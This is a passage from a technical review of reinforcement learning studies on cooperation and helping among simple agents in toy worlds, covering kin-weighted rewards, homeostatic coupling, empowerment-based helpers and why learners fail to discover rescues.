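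Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent with genotype 1, 1, 1, 1 and another with 1, 1, 1, 0. Three of the four positions match, so h is 3/4. To see what this does, suppose that a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2:

| First player | Second player | First player's own reward | Second player's own reward | First player's inclusive reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
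| cooperates | cooperates | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| cooperates | defects | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| defects | cooperates | 2 | −1 | 1.25 |
| defects | defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever the second player does, the first player's own reward is higher if it defects, but its inclusive reward is 0.5 higher if it cooperates. This difference is h·b − c, so cooperating gives the higher inclusive reward when h·b exceeds c.

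Rosseau and colleagues tested this with simple learners that keep a table of how much each action has earned and count only the immediate reward (a discount factor of 0). In the first experiment, 64 agents all played one another, one for each possible genotype of six genes with two variants each. Each agent could tell its opponents apart but couldn't see their genes or past moves. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them exceeded c/b and to defect against the rest. With ordinary rewards, they always defected.

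Any agent that learns its best action will follow this threshold, so the experiment mainly confirms that the learners could find it. But similarity allows a pattern that fixed teams rule out, in which A cooperates with both B and C while B and C defect against each other. This should happen if A shares 60 per cent of its genes with each of them, they share only 20 per cent with each other, and a gift is worth twice what the giver loses.

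In the second experiment, agents could not recognise each other, so they had to treat all their neighbours alike. Rosseau and colleagues placed eight communities of eight agents on a network, with one three-gene genotype per community and an average of nine neighbours per agent. They varied the likelihood of links between communities relative to links within them. When the two are equally likely, the average similarity between neighbours is about 0.49, so cooperation is worthwhile only if b is at least about twice c. When links between communities are a tenth as likely, the average rises to about 0.75 and b need only be about 1.3 times c. In line with this, agents cooperated more when most of their neighbours shared their genotype and when b was large. Some agents also cooperated under ordinary rewards, presumably because of how they learned, since defecting always earned more immediate reward.

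None of these agents were born, reproduced or died. Rosseau and colleagues plan to add birth, reproduction and death in Neural MMO, a survival game with many agents, and propose several rewards. One gives an agent, at every step, the sum of its similarities to all living agents. Another gives only the change in that sum, so a birth adds the newborn's similarity once and a death subtracts the dead agent's similarity once. This second reward has the same structure as the reward for reducing a drive. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, saving a relative with similarity h that then lives indefinitely is worth about 99h under the first reward, but only about h under the second.

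### Relatives and partners

The condition for giving under a shared reward has the same form as Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964. The rule holds that natural selection favors helping a relative when r·b > c, where b is the recipient's gain in reproduction, c is the helper's loss, and r is their relatedness. In 2005 another biologist, Gilbert Roberts, proposed a similar rule for individuals that benefit from each other's survival. In *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict*, Stewart, Pilgrim and Raihani (2024) write it as s·b > c, where s is the helper's *stake*, a measure of how much the helper benefits from the partner's gains.

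An agent can have a stake in another's survival without being related to it or repaid by it. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* gives the example of animals that live in the shade of a tree. The animals gain by keeping the tree alive, even though it grows leaves for its own benefit and never notices their help.

In each rule, some fraction of the recipient's benefit counts in the helper's favor, and helping is worthwhile when that fraction exceeds what the helper gives up. The reason the benefit counts is different in each case. A relative carries copies of the helper's genes, so the genes for helping can spread even if the helper never benefits. With a stake, the benefit returns to the helper through what the partner does later, so the helping is instrumental. With a coupling weight, nothing needs to return to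 the helper, because the programmer has made the partner's reward part of what training maximises. This produces other-regarding helping.

The stall inequality is Roberts's rule with s equal to D, the degree of dependence. If a stalled player loses 1 point per step and its healthy partner loses D, a rescue brings the healthy player D points for every point it brings the other. When a death ends the episode, the stake depends on the helper's later rewards and can be zero or negative. Stewart and colleagues point out that a sufficiently negative stake favors spite. An agent that loses 1 point for every step it lives has such a stake.

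One individual's stake in another can change quickly, unlike their relatedness, which is fixed. Stewart and colleagues mention two footballers who play for the same club but for different countries, so each gains from the other's success in a club match and loses by it when their countries play each other. In Frog and Toad, the leader's stake in its partner goes from 0 to 1 within a single stall, when the leader runs out of free spaces. A coupling weight, by contrast, stays the same unless somebody changes it.

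Rosseau and colleagues report that their results match Hamilton's rule. The form matches, but h is not relatedness. Stewart and colleagues define relatedness as the chance that two individuals share a gene variant beyond the chance for any two members of the population. Where each gene has two equally common variants, strangers match at half their positions, so their h averages about 0.5 while their relatedness is 0. Two agents with h = 3/4 have a relatedness of 1/2. Under Hamilton's rule, they would be indifferent between cooperating and defecting in the worked example above, but the inclusive reward makes them cooperate. Because h, unlike relatedness, cannot be negative, the inclusive reward never favors spite.

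The learners were also given their weights. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* put the rule to a harder test, using robots whose behaviour evolved. The rule correctly predicted when altruism would evolve, even though the robots' genes interacted in ways that break several of its usual assumptions.

For someone building a toy world, the choice between a stall, a shared death and a shared reward also decides how soon a failure to help affects the agent that could have helped:

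| | Stall | Death ends the episode | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss | The stalled partner, and the helper in proportion to D | Both agents if their later rewards are positive; a helper whose later rewards add up to 0 loses nothing | The partner, and the helper in proportion to w |
| When the loss reaches the helper | As soon as it has no free space left | At the partner's death, perhaps many steps after the first chance to help | On the same step as the partner's loss |
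| Side effects to expect | Late rescues, and no help for a partner likely to recover alone | Partners that stay alive but hungry; neglect or harm if later rewards are negative | Lazy partners, and gifts to partners that are in no trouble |

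## Seeing a partner's need and being moved by it

To help at the right moment, an agent needs to know that its partner is in trouble and have a reason to act. An agent with a coupling weight has the reason but may be unable to tell how hungry its partner is, while another agent may see the hunger perfectly but gain nothing by relieving it. Yoshida and Man built both kinds of agent to find out what the knowledge and the reason each contribute.

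### Three worlds and four kinds of agent

Yoshida and Man name their conditions after two kinds of empathy. Under cognitive empathy, an agent observes its partner's energy level. Affective empathy is the coupling already described, in which an agent earns reward for lowering H(own) + w·H(partner), where w is 0.5.

| Condition | Agent observes its partner's energy | Partner's drive counts in the agent's own |
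|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| Cognitive | yes | no |
| Affective | no | yes |
| Full | yes | yes |

The comparison covers three worlds. The first is the food-sharing world, where the Possessor only chooses between eating and passing. The second is a corridor with five positions. The Partner cannot leave the left end, and the food is at the right end. The Possessor can walk either way, pick up food, eat it, or carry it to the Partner and hand it over. Energy is now a number with a set point of 0. It falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 with each piece of food, and the episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1.

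Keeping both agents alive in the corridor is easy for a Possessor that knows how. A delivery takes ten steps: one to pick up the food, four to walk left, one to pass it and four to walk back. The Possessor can then pick up and eat a piece itself in two more steps. One piece makes up for about 33 steps of energy use, so the Possessor needs to work for only 12 steps in every 33.

The largest world is an open field where both agents move, gather food, eat and share. Energy falls by 0.001 per step, and an agent below −0.7 can no longer move. While both are mobile, each has a 0.0005 chance per step of an accident that drops its energy to −0.7. Unless its partner brings it food, the injured agent reaches −1 after about 300 steps, and the episode ends for both.

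Waiting makes a rescue more expensive here, which it does not do in Frog and Toad. A piece of food restores 0.1, so one piece gets an injured agent moving if it arrives within about 100 steps, whereas after 200 steps the agent needs at least three. (In Yoshida and Man's 2024 version a piece restored 0.3, which made late rescues cheaper.)

All the agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected and limits how far the policy can change in one update. Each network had a memory of earlier observations. Training lasted 25,000 steps in the food-sharing world, a million in the corridor and 20 million in the field. In the field, both agents used the same network and learned from each other's experience.

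### When passing food is worthwhile

The food-sharing world is small enough that one can work out by hand which choice a coupled Possessor should make. The calculation below is this report's own. Drive is again about 0.05 at high energy and 3.0 at low energy, a difference of 2.94.

Suppose the Possessor is fed and the Partner is hungry. If the Possessor eats, its own energy stays high and the Partner stays hungry, so the total drive on the next step is 0.05 + 3.0w. If it passes the food, the Partner's drive falls to 0.05, but the Possessor has a 10 per cent chance of going hungry. The expected total is then 0.05 + 0.1 × 2.94 + 0.05w. Passing gives the lower total when

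2.94w > 0.1 × 2.94, that is, when w > 0.1.

The size of the drive cancels, so the threshold is simply the Possessor's chance of going hungry. At w = 0.5, the expected benefit of passing is five times its expected cost. The same comparison for the other states gives these thresholds:

| Possessor's energy | Partner's energy | Passing is better when |
|---|---|---|
| high | low | w > 0.1 |
| high | high | w > 1 |
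| low | low | w > 1 |
| low | high | w > 10 |

When w is 0.5, a Possessor that can see its Partner should therefore feed itself first if both are hungry, and pass food only when it is fed and the Partner is hungry. A fed Partner stays fed for ten steps on average, so the Possessor should pass food about once every eleven steps.

A coupled Possessor that cannot see its Partner can only use the time since its last pass to decide when to pass again. If we ignore discounting, it does best by passing every second step. The total drive then averages about 0.22 per step above its minimum, compared with 0.24 if it passes every third step and 0.16 if it can see its Partner. Sight therefore makes helping more efficient, but whether the Possessor helps at all depends on the weight.

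### What the agents learned

The trained agents' behavior roughly matched this calculation. In the food-sharing world, Possessors that could observe the Partner's energy but were not coupled to it passed food about as rarely as the purely selfish ones, and episodes stayed short throughout training. With coupling, both agents survived for long periods. Possessors that were coupled but couldn't observe the Partner passed food often, apparently as a precaution. Those that could also observe the Partner passed food more often when the Partner was hungry.

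In the corridor and the field, only coupled agents also kept each other alive. In the corridor, a coupled Possessor that could not see its Partner fed it at many different energy levels, so the Partner's drive varied widely. In one sequence from the field, an agent ran too low on energy to move. The other collected a piece of food and brought it back, and the first agent started moving again.

The uncoupled agents let their partners starve although this ended the episode for both, probably because a well-fed agent rewarded for reducing its own drive loses nothing when the episode ends. Neither paper tests this explanation. In the corridor and the field, discounting would also weaken any reason to help. A Partner in the corridor that starts at its set point and gets no food lasts 333 steps, and the study's discount factor of 0.99 reduces a reward that far off to less than 4 per cent of its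 value. In the food-sharing world an unfed Partner lasts only about 20 steps, so discounting explains little there.

Yoshida and Man conclude that perceiving a partner's need does not by itself drive helping. This fits the rewards in their food-sharing world, where the uncoupled Possessor's reward did not depend on the Partner's hunger, so knowing about the hunger could not change the best action. But observation is useful to any agent whose own reward depends on what it observes, so the conclusion wouldn't hold in Frog and Toad, where a selfish leader at the edge of the window can look for a fly above its partner to decide whether a rescue is needed.

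### Reading hunger from the outside

So far, each agent had received its partner's exact energy level. Animals have to judge a partner's state from posture, voice or face. In a further experiment, Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same fixed "encoder", a small network with random weights that turned an agent's energy level into five visible numbers. These numbers stood in for an emotional expression.

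The Possessor then trained a second network, the decoder, to estimate energy from expression. It used its own energy and expression, both of which it knew, and adjusted the decoder to reduce the squared error between actual and decoded energy. It then applied the decoder to the Partner's expression. In the coupled conditions, half of the drive corresponding to the Partner's decoded energy was added to the Possessor's own drive. The Possessor could observe either the Partner's raw expression or its decoded energy. For comparison, Yoshida and Man also ran each condition with a decoder that kept its random starting weights.

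The results for the corridor are the average number of steps for which both agents survived, with 95 per cent confidence intervals over 20 runs:

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only, raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Observation only, decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupling and raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
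| Coupling and decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

When Possessors could only observe their Partners, the Partners survived about 350 steps, close to the 333 that an unfed Partner would last, so the Possessors delivered practically no food. Coupling through a trained decoder raised survival six- to eightfold. With coupling, survival did not differ significantly between Possessors that observed the raw expression and those that observed the decoded energy, presumably because the policy network could learn to interpret the expression.

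Oddly, even untrained decoders often tripled survival, although a random network has not learned what the Partner's expression means. This did not happen in the food-sharing world. Yoshida and Man suggest that the corridor's continuous energy levels may be responsible, but they leave the question open.

With 20 runs, an interval of ±800 implies a standard deviation of around 1,700 steps, which is larger than the two averages near 1,150. Since no run can last less than zero steps, most were probably short and a few very long, as one would expect if success depended on luck. A random decoder turns the Partner's energy into an arbitrary number, and in some runs the square of that number happens to grow as the Partner starves. The Possessor can then lower its total drive by delivering food, even though the decoded energy is wrong.

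A weak signal might be enough in the corridor because a well-fed Possessor loses little more than time by making a delivery. Walking uses no more energy than standing still, and if a Possessor at its set point ate the food itself, its energy would rise above the set point and its reward would fall by 1 point. In the food-sharing world, every pass carries a one-in-ten risk of hunger, which a weak signal could not outweigh. Nobody has tested this explanation, but one could check whether the long runs were those in which the decoded drive rose with hunger.

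An agent that judges others by itself needs them to be similar to it. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, applied the same idea to rewards and then made the agents differ. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then used this model to estimate the others' rewards from what it saw them do. In one game, Escape Room, at least three of five agents must pull a lever on the same step to open a door. Each agent that pulls loses 1, and any agent standing at the door when it opens gets 10. Selfish learners never learned to pull the lever. Two versions of the new method reached the best possible group total of 17, as did agents that could read the others' true rewards.

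In Cleanup, the game in which an agent must leave the orchard to clean a river, Mohamed and colleagues had two of the five agents value an apple at 2 instead of 1. The others could not detect this, because they valued every apple as if they had eaten it themselves. The group's total was still about the same as when agents could read the true rewards, and the worst-off agent did better. But no method gave more apples to the agents that valued them more. The mismatch was also mild, since all five agents wanted apples. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot handle agents whose rewards come from entirely different events.

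An agent also can't recognise a reward it has never received. In Escape Room, an agent that has never gone through the open door can't infer what another agent gains by doing so. One version of the method failed for this reason until it also estimated how promising the other agent's position was. A hunger decoder could have the same problem. A Possessor that always keeps itself well fed will have few examples of starvation to train on, although starvation is the state it most needs to recognise in its Partner.

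### A controller that can be taken apart

Trained networks are hard to inspect, so Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, wrote a controller by hand that does not learn. It simulates possible sequences of actions and picks the one with the best score for its own predicted internal state. Its distress is how far its energy falls below a set point, and coupling adds w times the partner's estimated shortfall. The score combines this coupled distress with the strength of a signal that persists from step to step, valence (how good the state is), and arousal. Valence and arousal also depend partly on coupled distress.

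Sanyal also let the actor's episode continue after the partner died, so that the actor had no hidden incentive to keep the partner alive and any help would have to result from the coupling.

In the simplest task, the Possessor has energy 0.55, the Partner has 0.20, and there is one piece of food. An exact calculation shows that the controller eats the food when w is below about 0.91 and passes it when w is higher. The main runs used a w of 0.95. If the Possessor eats the food, it ends with 0.79 and the Partner with 0.19. If it passes the food, it ends with 0.54 and the Partner with 0.44.

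Passing moves 0.25 units from one agent to the other, so the Partner's distress has to count for nearly as much as the Possessor's own. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing world, the threshold was only 0.1, because a fed Possessor that passes food merely risks going hungry. The threshold for w depends on what the helper gives up and what the partner gains, so 0.91 applies only to this task.

The threshold also depends on how Sanyal weighted the four quantities, and a different weight on arousal would move it. Without coupling, passing scores 0.400 lower than eating. At w = 0.95 it scores 0.077 higher, mainly because the valence penalty for passing shrinks from 0.500 to 0.100. Valence and coupled distress still slightly favour eating, but passing wins because it lowers arousal, an effect that favours passing by 0.208, up from 0.150 without coupling.

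In a longer task, the Possessor starts in the middle of a corridor with food at the left-hand end, the Partner at the right-hand end and a hazard between them. Each episode lasts 18 steps, and the controller plans ten steps ahead. Without coupling, the Possessor fetches the food, eats it and then idles. With coupling, it carries the food across the corridor and passes it to the Partner at step 9. This raises the Partner's final energy from 0.02 to 0.27 and lowers the Possessor's from 0.745 to 0.605. Giving the controller access to the Partner's state without coupling changes nothing in either task.

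Sanyal then damaged the controller in selected places. When he switched off the coupling, or fed it an incorrect value for the Partner's energy, the helping stopped in both tasks. A sham operation, which left the coupling intact, had no effect. The controller thus helps only when the extra signal carries accurate information about the Partner. The tasks are deterministic and gave identical results under 64 random seeds, so the results have no statistical uncertainty, but they are evidence about this controller only.

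Coupling didn't always lead to a rescue. Sanyal varied w, the weight an agent gives its partner's distress, from 0 to 1 at three levels of metabolic load, which changed how much energy agents used at rest and in motion and how much they got from food. At low load the controller helped whenever w was 0.25 or more, though it gave up far more of its own energy at w = 1. At medium and high load it never helped at any weight, which an observer who saw only the outcome could mistake for indifference. Higher load makes a trip use more energy and reduces what the Partner gains, so even an agent that gives its partner's distress full weight may find no plan worth carrying out within ten steps.

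### Whether the designer has written in the answer

If a programmer wants an agent to feed its partner and rewards it for reducing the partner's hunger, it is hardly a discovery that the agent then feeds its partner. In Yoshida and Man's case the objection is plainly right about the motive. Writing out the coupled reward gives

β[H(own, now) − H(own, next)] + w·β[H(partner, now) − H(partner, next)].

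The second part is w times the reward the Partner would get for its own recovery, so homeostatic coupling is a form of shared reward.

Sanyal replies that his controller is different because its score contains no separate term for the partner's welfare. The partner's distress enters earlier, as part of the actor's own distress, and the helping disappears when he cuts that connection. But this coupled distress is one of the four scored quantities, with a weight of −0.4. Expanding it gives −0.4 times the actor's distress plus −0.4w times the partner's, and the second part is a term for the partner's welfare. The lesions don't distinguish between the two descriptions, because deleting an explicit welfare bonus would also have stopped the helping.

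Coupled distress in Sanyal's controller still differs from a bonus added to the final score in one way. It also lowers the actor's prediction of its own energy, so the partner's need interferes with how the actor regulates itself. Sanyal did not run a version with such a bonus, so it is unknown whether this difference ever affects what the agent does.

The designer supplied the motive in both studies, but not the behaviour. Yoshida and Man's reward has no term for fetching food, carrying it four steps or feeding the hungrier agent first, so the learner had to discover these behaviours. Their experiments are better evidence about how an agent acts on a motive to help than about where such a motive comes from.

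It is also somewhat unclear which motive the designer has supplied. Psychologists ask whether people who feel for somebody in distress help for that person's sake or to end their own discomfort. In-Mind's article *Altruism* explains how experimenters try to separate these motives by giving some people an easy way to stop witnessing the suffering. Those who only want to end their own discomfort should help less when they can leave.

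A coupled agent with a decoder would probably fail this test. The Possessor in Yoshida and Man's corridor could not turn away from its Partner, but suppose it could, and that a Partner out of sight added nothing to its drive. With the Partner's energy at −0.9, turning away would earn the Possessor about 40 points at once, while delivering a piece of food would earn about 8.5. It would lose the 40 points if it looked back, so it would do best never to look. An agent coupled directly to its partner's true energy could not escape by looking away. With a decoder, however, the agent's drive depends on its estimate of the partner's condition, and it can change that estimate without feeding the partner.

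### Helping by widening a partner's options

Coupling requires a designer to specify what counts as distress. A helper could instead try to expand what its partner can do. *Empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions can affect its future. Formally, it is the largest amount of information that a sequence of the agent's actions can carry about the state that follows. In a world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. A player in Frog and Toad with no energy and no fly overhead can only stay in its current state, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If a gift of energy let it reach four positions, its empowerment would be log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A helper that maximises its partner's empowerment would therefore revive the partner, even with no term for energy or hunger in the helper's objective.

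Game designers have used this idea for computer-controlled companions. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) describes earlier work in which a companion that maximises the player's empowerment has a reason to protect and help them. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) takes a related approach, training a helper to increase the number of choices open to another agent. The helper can learn to do this from observation, without access to a simulator.

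Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, compared selfish and helpful agents. They joined the tips of two pendulums with an elastic tendon and let each agent turn only its own hinge. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, a much stronger agent tended to swing upright and hold the weaker one down, while agents of similar strength could both get upright. Neither agent got upright with a maximum torque below about 0.5. When the right-hand agent instead maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left-hand agent got upright in many cases where it could not have done so alone. A stronger helper could get weaker partners upright.

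Shah and colleagues also build in the motive to help, since they specify whom each helper serves. In a simulated flock of 100, they programmed 99 agents to maximise the empowerment of one leader. The leader then flew in the opposite direction to the rest, while the others lined up with one another and gave up their own freedom of direction. Reversing the sign of the objective reverses the behaviour. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) proposes game opponents that minimise the player's empowerment, and a negative coupling weight would likewise reward an agent for making its partner hungrier.

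An empowerment helper and a coupled helper would also act at different times. In Yoshida and Man's field, an agent with an energy of −0.6 moves as freely as one at 0. An empowerment helper that looks three steps ahead would see no loss of options until its partner was about to drop below −0.7, so it would rescue the partner but do nothing to prevent the collapse. A coupled helper has a reason to act earlier, because the partner's drive grows steadily with its distance from the set point. The empowerment helper would also act earlier if it looked further ahead, but that takes much more computation.

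A helper trained to serve one agent may leave others worse off. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grid worlds with walls and movable boxes, and trained the assistant to maximise the user's empowerment. In 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do, the bystander had less empowerment than it did with an assistant that acted at random. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved any box, but it left that one in place because the user's goal never appeared in the corner.

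An assistant trained to guess the user's goal and help the user reach it did more harm when it could also freeze the bystander for three steps. It then reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96 per cent of layouts, compared with 27 per cent for the assistant that maximised empowerment and could also freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the second assistant had less reason to stop the bystander moving because its calculations already allowed for the bystander's movements, which it assumed were random.

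Yang and colleagues also trained the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward. The sum gave both equal weight, and the researchers see no ground truth for deciding whom a designer should put first.

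## Why learning agents often fail to discover helping

An agent may not learn to help even when its reward makes helping worthwhile, whether through a stall or a coupling weight. During training, it has to find the right actions, usually by chance (exploration). It then has to connect them with a reward that may come many steps later, and only after its partner has also acted (credit assignment). An agent that fails at either can behave exactly like one with no reason to help.

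### Stumbling on a delivery

In Yoshida and Man's corridor, the food lies four cells from the Partner. To deliver it, the Possessor picks it up, walks left four times and passes it, which takes six actions. It chooses each action from five options (walk left, walk right, pick up, eat, pass), so an untrained agent choosing at random gets all six right once in 5⁶ = 15,625 tries on average.

That figure overstates the difficulty, because an agent that steps the wrong way can still deliver the food later, as long as it doesn't eat it first. Let pᵢ be the chance that a random agent carrying food delivers it from i cells away, and assume that passing food to nobody has no effect. Actions that change nothing only waste a step, so in the middle of the corridor the agent is equally likely to move closer, move away or eat, and pᵢ = (pᵢ₋₁ + pᵢ₊₁) / 3. At the Partner's end p₀ = (1 + p₁) / 3, and at the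 food p₄ = p₃ / 2. Solving these equations gives p₄ = 1/89. A random agent would therefore deliver about one piece of food in 89, or a few hundred pieces over the million steps of training that Yoshida and Man used.

It would eat the other 88, however, and eating when hungry earns an immediate reward. As the agent learns to eat, it acts less randomly. Many learners take a random action with probability ε and otherwise take the action they currently rate highest, and ε shrinks during training. With ε at 0.05 and five actions, the agent takes each action other than the highest-rated one 1 per cent of the time, so a particular sequence of six such actions occurs about once in a trillion tries. An agent that hasn't discovered a long sequence early on is unlikely to discover it later.

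The odds also get worse when several agents have to act correctly on the same step. If each picks at random from five actions, two agents succeed one time in 25 and four agents one time in 625.

### Connecting a gift with its return

Q-learning, one of the simplest learning methods, keeps a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After each step, it moves the value of the action just taken part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. If only the delivery earns a reward in the corridor, the first delivery raises only the value of passing. The second raises the value of the last step to the left, because that step leads to the state where passing now has a higher value. The value of picking up the food doesn't change until the sixth delivery. Methods that replay stored experience, or carry rewards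 back over several steps at once, need fewer deliveries.

Helping is harder to credit than feeding oneself, because the agent loses reward immediately and any return depends on its partner. Suppose helping reduces the agent's reward by c, and a partner that uses the help well later brings the agent a discounted reward of b. If the partner uses help well a fraction u of the time, helping is worth ub − c, which is positive only when u exceeds c/b. In the stall inequality, b was about 5.9 for a partner with a one-in-ten chance of recovering alone. At that value, a rescue with c = 0.25 is worthwhile even if the partner wastes 19 out of 20 rescues, while a rescue with c = 3 is worthwhile only if the partner uses more than half of them well. An agent that rates a rescue with a large c as a loss early in training may therefore be right, given how its partner behaves at that stage.

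### Learning alone and learning together

In a simple example, one agent, the holder, can keep a gate open for another, the walker. If the holder stays put while the walker goes through, each gets a reward of 1. If the holder moves away, the gate shuts on the walker and each gets −1. If the walker waits, each gets 0. Each agent has five actions, and only one of the holder's keeps the gate open.

In independent learning, each agent observes the state, picks one of five actions, receives a reward and updates its own table. The walker's table has one value for going through, averaged over the holder's actions. While the holder acts at random, that average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. Waiting is worth 0, so the walker learns to wait. The holder then gets 0 whatever it does and never learns that staying put is useful. Neither agent can learn the value of a combination of actions, because each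 table records only the average reward for that agent's own actions.

A central learner keeps one table for both agents, with a value for each of the 25 combinations of their actions. Once it has tried "stay, go" a few times, it has a high value for that combination, even if the other 24 turned out badly. But its table doesn't show how much each agent contributed, and it has five times as many values to learn in every state as a learner that controls one agent. With four agents, it would have 625 values per state.

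A compromise is *centralised training with decentralised execution*, in which the algorithm uses information from all the agents during training, but each agent acts alone afterwards. Value Decomposition Networks (VDN) learn one value per agent and add them up to get the team's value. QMIX combines them more flexibly, but raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. Neither can represent the gate if both agents choose at once, because for the other agent, going through is better than waiting when the holder stays and worse when it leaves. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) gives each agent its own policy and uses a shared estimate of future reward to judge how well each action turned out. Independent PPO (IPPO) doesn't share this estimate between agents.

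Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026, *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*) tested whether a joint table helps in practice by comparing independent and central Q-learning in a game where two predators chase two prey. They varied the agents' speed and stamina, used two grid sizes, and trained each pairing of methods for 200,000 episodes with ten random seeds. Both methods store every value in a table, so neural networks can't be the cause of any difference.

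Central learners did worse in both roles on both grids. Their predators took up to 18.2 steps longer to make the two captures that ended an episode, and their prey lost up to 24.4 steps of survival. Part of the reason may lie in how they acted. Each agent averaged the joint table over its partner's five possible actions, then took its own best action. At the gate this gives (1 − 4) / 5 = −0.6 for going through, the same as an independent learner's estimate, even though the winning combination is in the table. Atif and colleagues therefore also ran a version in which both predators acted on the best combination:

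| | 5×5 grid | 8×8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Possible states | about 280,000 | 11.3 million |
| Share of states the agents visited | nearly all | about half |
| Effect on capture time of acting on the best combination | 42% shorter with faster prey and unlimited stamina; little or no gain elsewhere | 6 to 15% longer |
| Visits in which the team had never tried its top-rated combination | 14 to 27% | 80 to 94% |

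On the larger grid, the predators mostly acted on combinations they had learned nothing about. All values started at zero and most rewards were negative, so untried combinations looked best. The predators had tried so few combinations that the comparison between methods depended on how the program broke ties. In four of the six settings, making independent learners choose randomly between equal values, instead of taking the first action on the list, changed which method had the shorter chases.

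The study is still under review, and it has limited bearing on enforced interdependence because one predator can catch a prey alone. It does show that a joint table is useful only if the agents have tried the joint actions. If neither agent has found a rescue by chance, that rescue is missing from both kinds of table.

### Agents that shield each other from lasers

*Laser Learning Environment* (Molinghen, Avalos and colleagues, 2024) presents a grid world built around the problem that one agent's mistake can hurt another. Agents of different colours must reach exits that lie beyond laser beams. A beam kills any agent of another colour that enters it, and the game ends. An agent of the beam's colour can safely block it so that others can cross behind. Blocking counts as help in a modest sense, because the blocker gives up turns it could have used to reach its own exit.

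All the agents share one reward: 1 for each gem collected, 1 for each agent that exits, 1 more when everyone is out, and −1 for each death. Crossing a beam earns nothing. Molinghen and colleagues use the term *zero-incentive dynamics* for cases like this, where agents must get through a bottleneck to succeed but receive no reward for doing so. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) later made the definition exact. In a graph where each point is a state and each arrow is a possible move, a bottleneck is a smallest set of arrows whose removal cuts the start off from the goal. It has zero-incentive dynamics if none of those moves earns more than the ordinary reward, which is usually zero.

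The 2024 experiments used a map with four agents, three lasers and four gems, on which a perfect run takes about 30 steps and scores 9. They trained independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX 20 times each, for a million steps per run. None reached 9, and at most half the agents got out. In the best learned policy, which scores 6, the red and yellow agents blocked beams for each other, collected gems and left, while green and blue stayed trapped behind a laser. Waiting for the other two would have added 3 points, one for each exit and one for finishing the level.

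The agents had learned how lasers work. In a smaller test with two agents and one beam, the network assigned a value of 2.56 to staying in the beam while a partner crossed, and about −1 to leaving it. Leaving the beam can kill the partner on the next step, so the penalty follows immediately. The reward for waiting for the green and blue agents comes many steps later, and only if they then reach the exits.

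Standard remedies did not help. Prioritised replay, which retrains most often on steps where the prediction was furthest off, lowered the score. Molinghen and colleagues suspect that it kept replaying deaths, which made the agents avoid lasers. No episode in those runs got more than half the agents out, so there was no success to replay. Crediting each reward to the previous three actions did worst, probably because the only reward within three steps often came from a death. A curiosity bonus for unfamiliar states made little difference, although three agents very occasionally escaped.

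Another possible explanation is that leaving green and blue behind was the better policy. After green's first gem, five rewards remain for a pair that leaves without them and eight for a team that waits. But the discount factor was 0.95, so if waiting delayed all eight rewards by ten steps or more, they would be worth less than the five.

A later experiment makes this unlikely. Molinghen and Lenaerts trained VDN, QMIX and three newer methods on the same map for four million steps. Two of the newer methods are designed to find useful intermediate goals, but neither did better than VDN. Molinghen and Lenaerts then added a bonus the first time each agent crossed each laser. They used *potential-based shaping*, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Every bonus equals the change in some measure of progress, so the bonuses largely cancel over an episode, as drive-reduction rewards do. With the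 bonus, the methods got all four agents out. The agents also received a record of the lasers they had crossed, which may have helped, but most likely waiting was already worthwhile without the bonus and training had failed to discover it.

On a smaller map, Molinghen and Lenaerts gave agents a bonus of fixed size between zero and four steps after the crossing, and agents learned better policies the sooner it came. The researchers also showed that rare rewards are only part of the difficulty. When they removed a few unrewarded moves from a small grid, a larger share of the remaining moves earned a reward, yet random agents reached the exit less often.

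Shaping requires a designer who already knows which steps matter. Without it, later results are no better. Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Certifying cooperation*, generated small laser maps and used a logic solver to check whether the agents could all reach the exits without anyone blocking a beam. In one group of maps they could, while in the other no solution within 25 steps avoided it. Two agents and one laser shared a 5×5 grid in both groups. Five algorithms trained on 500 maps from one group and then faced 500 new maps from the same group:

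| Average over five algorithms | Help unnecessary | Help required |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents exit | 70.2% | 0.1% |
| Exactly one agent exits | 21.6% | 58.5% |
| Neither exits | 8.2% | 41.4% |

On maps that required help, MAPPO got exactly one agent out in 86.7 per cent of episodes and both out in 0.2 per cent. The agent left behind was usually still alive when time ran out. A lone exit earns the team 1 and a joint exit earns it 3. An agent that enters an exit cannot come back, so a blocker that exits early puts the rest of the reward out of reach.

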